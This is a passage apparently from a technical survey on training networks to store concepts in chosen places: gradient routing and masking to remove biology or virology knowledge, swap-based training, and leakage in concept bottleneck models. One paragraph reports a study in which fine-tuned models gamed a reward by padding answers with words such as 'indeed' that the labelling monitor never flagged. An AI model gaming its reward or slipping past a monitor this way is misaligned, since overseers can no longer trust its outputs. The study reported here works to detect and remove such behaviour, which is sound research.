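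The reserved part must also be active when the network processes unlabelled examples. DEMix, an older design that Cloud and colleagues used for comparison, gives each kind of text its own set of neurons and switches off the others. Under this design, an unlabelled text would pass through z2 alone in the small network. The output would be 0.2, and training would raise a2 until it reached 1.

Cloud and colleagues tested absorption on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They reserved 64 extra neurons in each of five layers for stories about trees and forests, which made up a fifth of the data. When some of these stories had no label, deleting the neurons removed more of the topic than filtering out the labelled stories did, even after they retrained the models on 64 stories about trees. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust method.

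Deletion also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and many of its sentences became incoherent, even in a story about a kind girl called Lily. This may be partly because the masks were negative for the words most typical of the topic, so those words pushed the original neurons in the wrong direction.

Labels can also cover only part of a subject. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on biology papers (by 1.69). After they briefly trained the model on web text to repair the damage and retrained it on two of the biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before on biology and 0.03 higher on web text. The increase on biology was nearly as large when they left the 20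 routed tokens out of the loss, so the deletion did more than suppress those words. However, two papers gave the model very little to relearn from.

The same effect can be a fault when the aim is to isolate one concept. A designer who wants to remove virology benefits when the reserved neurons also take in unlabelled words, but the same process put Oregon and Texas into the coordinate for California. Gradient routing has no term that sets the boundary of a concept, so purity depends on how closely related the neighbouring concepts are.

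### Selective Gradient Masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published a version called Selective Gradient Masking. It reserves some feed-forward neurons and an attention head in every layer, and treats examples in three ways:

| Examples | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Whole network | All weights |
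| Confidently labelled as something else | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |

The method in the last row trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights, so that deleting them later does less damage. The forward pass is then no longer the same for every example.

The newer version of the method applies the mask to weights instead of activations. It calculates all slopes normally, then discards those for weights that should not learn. Masking activations changes the slopes that reach earlier layers, which disrupts training. It also lets later weights, such as the readout in the small network, learn from the target examples. When Shilov and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia with the older version, its final losses were about the same as those a model trained on filtered data had reached 20% of the way through training.

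To control how many labels were missing, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. As they left more of the Spanish stories unlabelled, filtering quickly failed, while Selective Gradient Masking declined more slowly. However, the model trained with Selective Gradient Masking learned English less efficiently. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English was about as good as the filtered model's after 80% of training.

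Shilov and colleagues also estimated how much Spanish the remaining weights had learned. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. They call this ratio leakage, which is different from leakage in the sense of surplus information in a concept's coordinates. The ratio was lower in larger models, from 8 to 64 million parameters, and in the largest it stayed below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

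These figures may be too favourable. Deleting weights can make some words extremely unlikely, which inflates the loss without removing much knowledge and makes the model look as though it had seen fewer Spanish tokens. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by retraining a single adjustment for each word, but not when they measured leakage. This problem is less likely to explain the trend with size, although the largest model is still tiny by current standards.

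They also looked for absorption directly by passing Spanish and English stories through a trained model without any masks. Spanish stories produced relatively larger updates in the reserved weights than in the others, as absorption predicts. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, and the size of an update does not show what the model learns from it. The model had also trained with perfect labels, so the test shows where a network that has already separated the languages would learn from unlabelled Spanish, not how the separation develops when labels are missing from the start.

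### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which gave each article one subject, so articles labelled as medicine or chemistry could still contain some biology. They compared a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, with a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

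The next table converts each loss into the amount of compute that an ordinary model would need to reach it, relative to full training.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general knowledge because the compute they saved on biology went to training on other articles. The penalty for routing is therefore 5% against an ordinary model (elsewhere Shilov and colleagues give the 6% mentioned earlier), but considerably more against a filtered one. But the routed model knew less biology than either filtered model, and more about related subjects than the strictly filtered one.

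This success is partly because the model never learned biology well. Even before deletion, its knowledge of biology was only 15% of what ordinary training gives, because biology had been kept out of most of the network. That is acceptable if nobody wants the biology, but it is a poor way to store knowledge that some users should have. A looser version, which shared more weights between subjects and reserved more neurons, reached 70% before deletion and fell to 12% afterwards, so it stored biology better but removed it less thoroughly.

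To test whether the biology knowledge was really gone, Shilov and colleagues retrained all of each model's weights on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. They counted the steps until the model predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. A model treated with RMU, a method that corrupts knowledge after training, took 50 steps. The weakly filtered model took 325, and the strictly filtered and routed models each took 350, or 92 million biology tokens.

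A model that is worse overall might also relearn more slowly. A repeat of the test therefore used filtered models whose training was stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the routed model's. The routed model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, but its loss on biology fell faster at first. Some of the biology was apparently only suppressed, though most of it was as hard to relearn as if the model had never seen the articles.

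### Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules

Selective Gradient Masking removes one subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, wanted one model that could serve different users with different specialised knowledge. Their method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), adds a small group of neurons, or *module*, for each specialised subject to the feed-forward part of every layer. The layer's output is

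h_out = core(h_in) + Σ mi · modulei(h_in),

where mi is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

For a virology text, the core and the virology module are both active. The module always learns from the text, while the core learns from it only some of the time, with a probability the designer sets. For a general text, the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes active too, so that the core works well with or without it. Roland and colleagues state that they place no constraints on the representations within each part. GRAM reserves weights for each module but adds the module's output to the core's, so they share the residual stream.

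They measured performance with a *compute ratio*. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts text on a topic as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The first experiment used a model with 26 million parameters and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. For comparison, they trained five separate models on filtered data. They also tested LoRA, which freezes a general model and trains a small add-on for each topic, and MaxEnt, which makes a finished model's predictions as uncertain as possible on the topics to be removed. The final column gives the ratio after retraining on 128 stories from each removed topic.

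| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A model that never saw the topics scores 0.78, so a ratio of 0.77 does not mean that removal failed. Children's stories have so much in common that a model can learn most of what it needs from the other 44 topics. The effect of removal is visible in what the model writes. Given an opening in which a boy hears a whirring noise outside his house, GRAM continued with an alien when the alien module was on and with small robots when it was off.

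Letting the core learn from specialised texts more often improves quality but weakens separation. When the core learned from all of these texts instead of none, scores rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics. When modules took part in training on every general text, the core came to rely on them, and its score dropped to 0.79 when they were off.

The next model had 800 million parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. It had four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens for each. GRAM and LoRA both nearly matched filtering while using a fifth of the training compute, because filtering needed five separate models. Retraining on about half a million tokens from a removed subject restored much of what MaxEnt had suppressed but had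 far less effect on the other three methods.

GRAM did better than LoRA when several subjects were active at once. GRAM's virology score was the same with all four modules active as with the virology module alone, although the model had never trained with all four active. LoRA got worse on every subject when its add-ons were combined. Roland and colleagues do not know why GRAM combines subjects more reliably.

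### Larger models and missing labels

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more data for larger models. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. The gap between kept and removed subjects widened with size for all three methods, probably because a larger model's advantage on virology depends more on specialised facts that general text doesn't teach. But the compute ratio is relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones, as Roland and colleagues note in a plain-language summary.

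Larger models also seemed to resist relearning more strongly, but the test became easier to pass as they grew. The retraining set stayed at about half a million tokens while the specialised data in the original training grew, so it was equivalent to roughly a fifth of a subject's training data for the smallest model but only 0.2% for the largest. The filtered models showed the same trend, so the trend provides little evidence about routing in particular.

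There was only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters was suspiciously high. Roland and colleagues traced this to a change in how they summed gradients. In the smaller models, gradients from general text had diluted what the modules learned, and showing the specialised texts three or four times as often made up for it. At 5 billion parameters they fixed the dilution but kept the extra repetitions, so the high score doesn't show that modules work better at that size.

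The methods differed most clearly when Roland and colleagues left out half of the labels in tests with a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled texts as general ones. For these texts, GRAM switched on the core and all the modules and trained them all. After its modules were removed, GRAM scored 0.60 on the specialised subjects, compared with 0.85 for each of the other two methods. Its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

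Absorption would explain this result, since the model can still use the virology module on virology text without a label, which leaves less for the core to learn. Roland and colleagues say they have not tested this explanation directly. They changed the size of the core and modules for this experiment because the original design did not perform well with missing labels.

A random half of the labels was missing, which is probably the easiest case. A real classifier tends to miss unusual examples, which have less in common with the examples that trained the reserved part. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on this harder case in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They applied routing when fine-tuning existing models, with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised training. In one small test, a model could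 earn extra reward by adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor that supplied the labels never flagged "indeed". Across six tests of this kind, deleting the reserved weights also suppressed the cheating that the monitor had missed. However, training in these tests also penalised any cheating that the monitor caught while the reserved weights were switched off.

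## Training by swapping activations between inputs

A concept loss can make a network encode a concept in chosen coordinates, but the output may still not depend on them, as in the bypassed version of the toy network. Copying activations from one input to another reveals this fault, and training on the results can correct it.

### The interchange intervention

An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. The researcher runs the network on both, copies the chosen activations from the source run into the base run, and lets the later layers compute an output from the mixture. If P is the projection onto the chosen subspace, the mixed representation is

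z′ = (z_base − P z_base) + P z_source.

When the subspace consists of whole coordinates, the swap overwrites them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a general theory that also covers variables spread across many coordinates.

The researcher also needs a *causal model*, here a short program with named intermediate values, to work out what the output should be after the swap. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. The program adds x and y, then adds z. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). Replacing the program's first sum with the one from the source changes its output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network stores that sum in the chosen units and uses it from there, swapping those units changes the network's output in the same way.

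Correct addition alone would not show this, because a network could add any two of the numbers first or add all three at once. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares these possibilities in GPT-2 small, an early language model, by testing a separate causal model for each.

### Turning the test into a loss

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned the test into a training method called *interchange intervention training*. For each pair of inputs, the loss measures the difference between the network's output after the swap and the program's output. The loss can be a squared error for numbers or, as in *CAuSE* (2025), a Kullback–Leibler divergence between two output distributions. The gradient flows back through both runs, so both the base and the source contribute to updating the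 weights below the swap.

Suppose the adding network has one chosen unit, h1, and one other unit, h2:

h1 = px + qy + rz
h2 = sx + ty + uz
output = h1 + h2

Ordinary training might produce h1 = x and h2 = y + z, which gives the right total for every input. With the base and source above, swapping h1 gives 4 + (2 + 3) = 9 instead of 12, and half the squared error is 4.5.

Averaged over many pairs of inputs made of independent random digits from 0 to 9, the slope of the loss is −8.25 for q, +8.25 for t and zero for the other four weights (8.25 is the variance of a random digit). Training therefore raises q and lowers t by the same amount, which moves y from h2 to h1 and leaves the ordinary output unchanged. The loss reaches zero only when h1 = x + y and h2 = z.

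In this network the loss enforces presence, purity, exclusivity and use together, but only because the output adds both units at full strength, so any misplaced information changes the answer. The guarantees are weaker when the readout can leave some information unused, as the four versions of the toy network show. When z1 from a source with c = 1 replaces z1 in a base with c = 0, the clean, impure and copied versions all correctly output 1, and only the bypassed version gives the wrong answer. The swap loss therefore trains use, which requires presence, but it does not penalise extra information or copies that the readout does not use.

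An example from Geiger and colleagues has the same limitation. Their network decides whether two inputs, a and b, are both true. One unit is 0.45a + 0.05b, the other is 0.05a + 0.5b, and the output is "true" if they add up to more than 1. The network is right on all four combinations of a and b but wrong on 6 of the 32 swaps. For instance, if the first unit's value comes from a source with a = 1 and b = 0, and the second unit's value comes from a base with a = 0 and b = 1, the output should be "true", but the units add up to only 0.95. One training step raised the two large weights by about 0.05 and adjusted the readout slightly. After that, every swap gave the right output, but the small weights stayed at 0.05, so each unit still depended slightly on the other input.

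No real input produces the pair of values in that failed swap, 0.45 and 0.5. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions on trained networks often create such unnatural states. If natural activations fill a circle of radius r, combining the horizontal position of its rightmost point with the vertical position of its top point gives a point outside the circle, 1.41r from its centre. Such a mixture is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. Swap training makes the network handle mixtures correctly, but does not guarantee that it uses the same pathway on ordinary inputs.

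The loss can also be used to search a trained network. Grant and colleagues describe distributed alignment search, which keeps the network frozen and trains the axes until swaps along some of them have the intended effect. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the axes with a non-linear map. A flexible enough map may fit too easily, and Grant and colleagues cite an argument that, under certain assumptions, any causal model can be aligned with a network. Fixing the coordinates first and then training the network removes the freedom to adjust the map.

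### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tried the method on images containing four handwritten digits. The top-left digit indicates which of the other three the network should report. The chosen parts were the four quadrants of an early layer, one for each digit. The test images placed digits in positions where those digits had never appeared during training. The "label loss" in the table trains a linear classifier to predict each digit from its quadrant, much like the concept losses described earlier.

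| Training | Test accuracy | Correct swaps, training images | Correct swaps, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Label loss | 0.0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| Swaps | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Swaps and label loss | 96.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
| Spliced images | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Swaps within one position only | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |

The jump in test accuracy is weak evidence about localisation, because it depended on swaps between positions, which gave the later layers the missing combinations of digit and position. Cutting and pasting quadrants of the images had nearly the same effect. The results on training images are more informative. The label loss made a digit easier to read from its quadrant but barely changed the share of correct swaps, so it did almost nothing to make the output depend on the digit there. Training with swaps within one position raised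 that share to 99.5%.

In a second task, a network received a written command and a map, and had to output the moves that would take an agent to the right object. Geiger and colleagues chose the coordinates for each concept, dividing one 75-number vector into three blocks of 25 for the object's size, colour and shape, and splitting a 100-number vector in half for the vertical and horizontal distances. On commands with new combinations of size and object, 36% of swaps gave the right sequence of moves after ordinary training, 46% with a label loss, 65% with the swap loss and 75% with both. On routes in a new direction, the best network reached only 12%, so the learned structure did not carry over to every kind of new input.

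The third task was to judge how two sentences are logically related. When trained on spliced sentences, BERT answered almost perfectly but got very few swaps right. Training with the swap loss brought both scores to nearly 100%, provided the chosen activations were in the middle layers or later.

All three tasks are artificial, and a program can compute the right answer after any swap. No such program exists for most properties of real text. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) used edited texts instead. Its data were restaurant reviews labelled for food, service, noise and ambiance, along with versions in which people had changed only one of these. If the base review praises the service and an edited version criticises it, the source can be any other review that criticises the service. After the swap, the new model should give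 the rating that the original model gives the edited review.

In the version of BERT trained this way, each concept had its own block of 192 activations. The source review, which supplies the swapped activations, usually differs from the base review in more than the concept being swapped. If the service block also carried information about the food and the readout used it, the predicted rating after the swap would be wrong. Training with varied sources therefore discourages a block from carrying information about other concepts, but only when that information affects the output.

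The method predicted the effects of edits much better than earlier explanation methods, with an error of 0.45 against 0.74 for BERT, and the model still rated reviews about as well as before. The method did less well when Wu and colleagues replaced the human edits with existing reviews that had the right combination of labels, which are cheaper to obtain. They also compared the swap loss with a label loss by checking which words in a sample review affected each block. "Loud" stood out for noise, and "friendly" and "waiter" for service, only after training with the swap loss. However, the service block also responded to "delicious", and the comparison used only one review.

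### Penalising effects outside the chosen units

Ordinary swap training never swaps the units outside the chosen set, so they can still affect the output. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a network that should compute 3x + 2 in one of its three units. Suppose the chosen unit computes 3x, the second computes x, the third computes 2 − x, and the output is their sum. For a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 4, swapping the chosen unit gives 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, which is correct. The loss is zero because the x terms in the other two units cancel.

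*Strict interchange intervention training* also swaps units outside the chosen set, one at a time, and penalises any change from the base input's correct answer. Swapping the second unit in this example gives 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 instead of 5, so the strict loss is positive. Each training step combines this loss with the original swap loss and an ordinary task loss.

Gupta and colleagues used the method to build small transformers that carry out known algorithms, so that researchers could test tools for finding such algorithms. They swapped whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. After ordinary swap training, components meant to be irrelevant often affected the output. After strict training, swapping one of these components changed at most 9% of answers in any of the main models, and almost none in most of those models.

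Setting the same components to zero often had a much larger effect. In one model, zeroing the median component outside the algorithm changed 75% of the answers. The loss allows this because it penalises only changes between inputs. If a unit always contributes 2, swapping its activation between inputs has no effect, but setting it to zero turns 3x + 2 into 3x. Zero may also be a value that the later layers do not normally receive, so Gupta and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give this test.

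Strict training does not show that the concept is only in the chosen subspace either. It removes copies in the complement that the network can use, but an unused copy can remain there. Gupta and colleagues list applying the method to subspaces as future work.

### Concentrating a behaviour after training

Strict training requires a plan of the whole algorithm. In *circuit condensation*, training starts from a language model that already has a behaviour and concentrates it into fewer connections. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, tested this on four behaviours, including *indirect object identification*, where the model completes "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Each prompt has a partner with the same form but a different answer. The method repeats four steps:

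1. Estimate how much closing each connection between components would affect the behaviour.
2. Close the weakest 30%. A closed connection passes on the activation from the partner prompt, so this is an interchange intervention on everything outside the remaining circuit.
3. Train a small add-on to the frozen weights until the output through the open connections matches the original model's.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the behaviour stays within five percentage points and the model predicts other text almost as well as before. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

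Across eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, the final circuits were smaller than those the best search found in the unchanged model in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same procedure without step 3 gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, the final circuit had 24 attention heads, compared with 61 in a similarly accurate circuit from the unchanged model.

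Closing the condensed circuit and leaving everything else open lowered accuracy on indirect object identification from 99% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Closing the same number of random connections left accuracy at 98%. This is good evidence that the model had no other working route to the answer. But the reduction in circuit size varied a lot between behaviours, and circuits for completing Python documentation were only 2.7 times smaller on average. The models also became slightly worse at predicting general text, with a median rise of 9% in perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

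In condensation, the ranking in step 1 determines which connections survive, so the location is not chosen beforehand. The method also applies to behaviours, not to concepts in a representation. But it shows that a few rounds of further training can undo much of the spreading that ordinary training allows. A similar loop could perhaps move an existing concept into a reserved subspace, but Senthil Kumar did not test this.

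### Storing "country" on a sphere or a helix

An entrant in a 2026 interpretability puzzle tried to make one small network meet several of the conditions, using losses like those above. The network takes a text's vector from a frozen sentence encoder and predicts eight yes-or-no properties, such as whether the text mentions a country, a food or a colour. The entrant reserved three of the 64 channels, or coordinates, in one layer for "country" and left the other 61 as the complement.

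The code for "country" was meant to form a shape in these three dimensions. In one network the shape was a sphere, with country texts on an inner shell and other texts on an outer one. In another it was a helix, with country texts close to its central curve and other texts further away. Both groups cover the full length and breadth of the shape, so no single direction separates them, only their distance from the sphere's centre or the helix's central curve.

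The entrant built up the training in stages. Most of the measurements are AUCs, where the AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random text with the property above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The geometry AUC uses the distance as its score. The effect is the average difference in the network's country logit when the three channels hold a typical point for "country" and when they hold one for "no country". These are the results for the sphere:

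| Stage | Geometry AUC | Effect | Linear probe, all 64 channels | Complement AUC | Mean task AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.2021 | 0.019 | 0.9996 | 0.9996 | 0.9975 |
| Even coverage | 0.5585 | 0.021 | 0.9993 | 0.9981 | 0.9974 |
| Distance matched to label | 0.9998 | 0.019 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.9962 |
| Pressure on output and linear copies | 0.9997 | 3.085 | 0.5743 | 0.5758 | 0.9799 |
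| Second adversary | 0.9997 | 3.500 | 0.6204 | 0.5728 | 0.9674 |

The first version imposed only the shape. A fixed formula turned the three channels into a point on or inside it, and the network trained only on its task. It predicted "country" almost perfectly without using the channels as intended. The geometry AUC was 0.20, which means distance tended to indicate the wrong label.

**Even coverage.** The points also clustered in parts of the shape. The next loss, an *optimal transport* loss, paired the texts in each batch with random target points so that every target had a partner, and pulled each pair together. This spread the points almost evenly, but the loss ignored the labels, so it could not put the two groups at the right distances.

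To match distance to the label, the entrant then did the pairing separately for texts with and without a country, and added two losses on the distance itself. This made the code nearly perfect, with a geometry AUC of 0.9998. Yet exchanging a "country" point for a "no country" point changed the logit by only 0.019, less than half a percentage point of probability. The complement still revealed the label with an AUC of 0.9998, and the later layers evidently used the label information there. Ordinary training had produced the same situation as in the bypassed version of the toy network.

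**Pressure on output and linear copies.** Some of the losses added in the fourth stage were meant to make the output use the code. One inserted target points for "country" and "no country", left the complement unchanged, and penalised the network if the country logit did not rise or fall accordingly or if the other seven logits changed. This is a swap loss with artificial points in place of activations from a source text. Another trained only the later layers, partly on states in which every text had the same average complement, so that only the three channels carried information about "country".

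The other losses were meant to remove the easy alternative. A one-layer adversary was trained to predict "country" from all 64 channels, while gradient reversal trained the encoder to make that prediction fail. Another penalty discouraged any single channel from correlating with the label. The coverage loss was also used again.

The effect rose to 3.1 and the complement AUC fell to 0.58. Because these losses were introduced at the same time, the results do not show which were necessary. For instance, removing the linear copy might have been enough to make the later layers read the sphere.

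The last stage added a second adversary, which saw only the 61 complement channels, and a matching correlation penalty. For the sphere, the complement AUC hardly changed, while the effect rose to 3.5, enough to move a probability from 15% to 85%. The helix benefited more, as its complement AUC fell from 0.61 to 0.57 and its effect rose from 1.9 to 2.7.

### Testing the finished "country" networks

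The entrant then froze both networks and altered the three channels on texts held out from training.

| Test | Change to the three channels | Result | Sphere | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Set to zero | Country AUC | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Replacement | Insert a target point for each label | Difference in country logit | 3.50 | 2.69 |
| Swap | Exchange codes between a text with a country and one without | Shift in country logit | 4.44 | 7.19 |
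| Path | Move gradually from the "country" distance to the other | Total change in country logit | 3.50 | 5.17 |

The replacement result is the least surprising, since training rewarded almost exactly that response. The swap test is more convincing because it uses codes the network computed for real texts. It moved the country logit 92 times as much as the other logits for the sphere, and 128 times as much for the helix. Along the path, the country logit fell at every step. Together with the ablation result, which was close to chance, these tests are strong evidence that both networks predict "country" from the chosen channels.

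The case for exclusivity is much weaker, because both adversaries were linear. A linear probe on all 64 channels scores 0.62, even though three of those channels contain "country" almost perfectly, as a sphere. A linear adversary could likewise miss a second shell in the other 61 channels. The ablation test suggests that the later layers would not use such a copy, but it could still exist. A non-linear probe on the 61 channels would be a better test.

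The design rules out purity because the label fixes only a point's distance from the centre of the sphere, and the coverage loss forces the directions to vary. The network adds no noise, so each direction must depend on something else about the text. The later layers seem to make little use of this information for the other seven properties, since the logits for those properties moved little in the swap test, but another readout could use it.

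The network also became worse at its main task. Mean task AUC for the sphere fell from 0.998 to 0.967. The whole loss was in the seven properties other than "country", whose average error in ranking pairs of texts rose from about 0.3% to 3.7%. The eight properties are supposed to be independent in this data, so removing "country" from the complement should not require removing anything else. The damage probably came from the training method, perhaps because the adversaries and correlation penalties disrupted channels that the other properties needed.

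These are single figures for two very small networks, with no indication of how much they vary between runs. The helix makes only one turn because the later layers could not reliably read a helix with three turns.

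## How later layers learn to read the stored concept

A concept in the chosen subspace affects the output only if the readout has learned to read it there. The later layers of the "country" networks used their code only after extra losses were added, and they never learned to read a helix with three turns. What a readout learns depends largely on the values it receives during training, which can come from the labels or the encoder.

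### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train a readout on concept coordinates. In *independent* training, the readout learns to predict the target from the true concept labels, while the encoder separately learns to predict those labels. The two work together only once both have finished training. In *sequential* training, the encoder learns first, and the designer then freezes it and trains the readout on its outputs. In *joint* training, both learn at once by lowering

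task loss + λ × concept loss.

A very large λ brings joint training close to sequential training, and a λ near 0 makes it ordinary training.

An independent readout is trained on exact labels, but at test time it receives predictions such as 0.7, some of them wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) calls this a mismatch between training and testing. A sequential readout is trained on the encoder's predictions, so it can learn to give less weight to concepts that the encoder predicts badly.

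Sampling is one way to reduce the mismatch. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes it alongside the soft and hard values discussed earlier. The model draws many sets of 0s and 1s, using each prediction as the probability of a 1, and averages the readout's answers. The readout therefore receives only 0s and 1s, and a concept with a prediction of 0.7 is a 1 in about 70% of the draws.

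The table combines results from Koh and colleagues with those from *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022), which repeated the bird experiment. All the models pass soft values or logits to the readout. The error for knees is the root mean square error on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | Knees, error (Koh) | Species right (Koh) | Species right (Havasi) | All 112 attributes right (Havasi) |
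|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% | 72.8% | 48.1% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% | 73.9% | 46.1% |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 0.418 | – | 75.4% | 47.7% |
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | – | – | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Joint, λ = 0.01 | – | 80.1% | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% | – | – |

The method makes little difference on knees, but joint training with a small λ clearly helps on birds. Galliamov and colleagues also found that joint training did better on birds, with 70.8% against 63.9% for independent training. The 0.1% in the last column looks worse than it is, because one wrong attribute out of 112 counts as a failure. An average of three or four mistakes per bird would bring the score close to zero.

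### Why joint training rewards smuggling

Havasi and colleagues explain the advantage with an example. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so those two labels cannot distinguish them. If the two animals are equally common, a readout that receives only these labels has a task loss of at least ln 2, or 0.693.

Suppose the encoder gives both concepts a probability of 0.95 for every picture. The concept loss is then 2 × 0.0513 = 0.1026. If the encoder instead outputs 0.96 for fur and 0.94 for tail when the picture shows a cat, and the reverse for a dog, the concept loss rises by only 0.0001, to 0.1027. The readout can now identify the animal by checking which probability is larger, so the task loss can fall by about 0.69, almost to zero. The total loss would fall even with λ = 1,000.

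The readout has to amplify a small difference. This is easier if the readout receives logits, the values before the logistic function, as it does in Koh and colleagues' bird models. The logits for 0.96 and 0.94 are 3.18 and 2.75. Multiplying their difference by 12 gives a score of about 5.1, which lowers the task loss to 0.006.

Smuggling also explains how a true correction can cause an error. If a user confirms that the dog has fur by setting the fur value to 1, it then exceeds the tail value, and the readout changes to "cat".

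Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, measured how much information a single coordinate can carry beyond the concept it is meant to represent. They trained models to predict the severity of knee arthritis using one of ten concepts at a time, and compared them with a readout that received that concept's true value. Averaged over the ten concepts, the error was 0.69 with the true value, 0.68 for independent models, 0.64 for sequential models and 0.47 for joint models. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42. In the joint models, one coordinate labelled as a single sign of arthritis therefore carried most of what the model could predict about severity.

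*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found the same effect when a concept was missing. The task was to predict whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, with labels for only two of them. The true values of those two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but a joint model with just two coordinates reached 0.999. Each coordinate also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

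Leakage can occur even when no concepts are missing. The 112 bird attributes fully determine the species in this data, yet joint training still helped. Havasi and colleagues explain that the encoders predict each attribute separately, so they cannot represent that two attributes exclude each other. They built a hard model that predicts the attributes one at a time, each depending on the ones before. It identified the species in 81.7% of photographs, about as many as the best joint models, and got all the attributes right in 81.4%. A better concept predictor can therefore recover some of the accuracy that otherwise comes from leakage.

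### Leakage without joint training

A sequential encoder never receives the task loss, so it isn't trained to put extra task information into its outputs. Its outputs can still contain more information about the task than the concept labels do. Mahinpei and colleagues trained an encoder to recognise fours and fives using pictures of digits that included neither, so the correct answer was always "no". They then froze the encoder and trained a readout to tell odd digits from even ones using only the encoder's two outputs. The readout was right 69% of the time, whereas one given the true labels would have been right only 50% of the time.

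The two probabilities varied with the shape of the digit, and the readout learned to use that variation. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports strong leakage for a similar reason in a "label-free" model, which gets its concept labels from a vision-language model. In that model, the readout took class information from the graded concept activations.

Independent training produces exactly the same encoder as sequential training, so the coordinates are no purer and carry the same surplus information. The independent readout has had no opportunity to learn to use that information.

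### Correcting a concept by hand

Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones to simulate help from an expert. On the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Without corrections, the independent model was slightly worse than the others, but it was the best when all ten concepts were corrected, because its readout had learned from true values. A joint model with λ = 0.01 became slightly worse when it received the true values.

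On the bird data, corrections did not help the main joint model. Its readout takes logits, and certainty has no finite logit, so Koh and colleagues inserted the 95th percentile of the training values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". When they gave the readout probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

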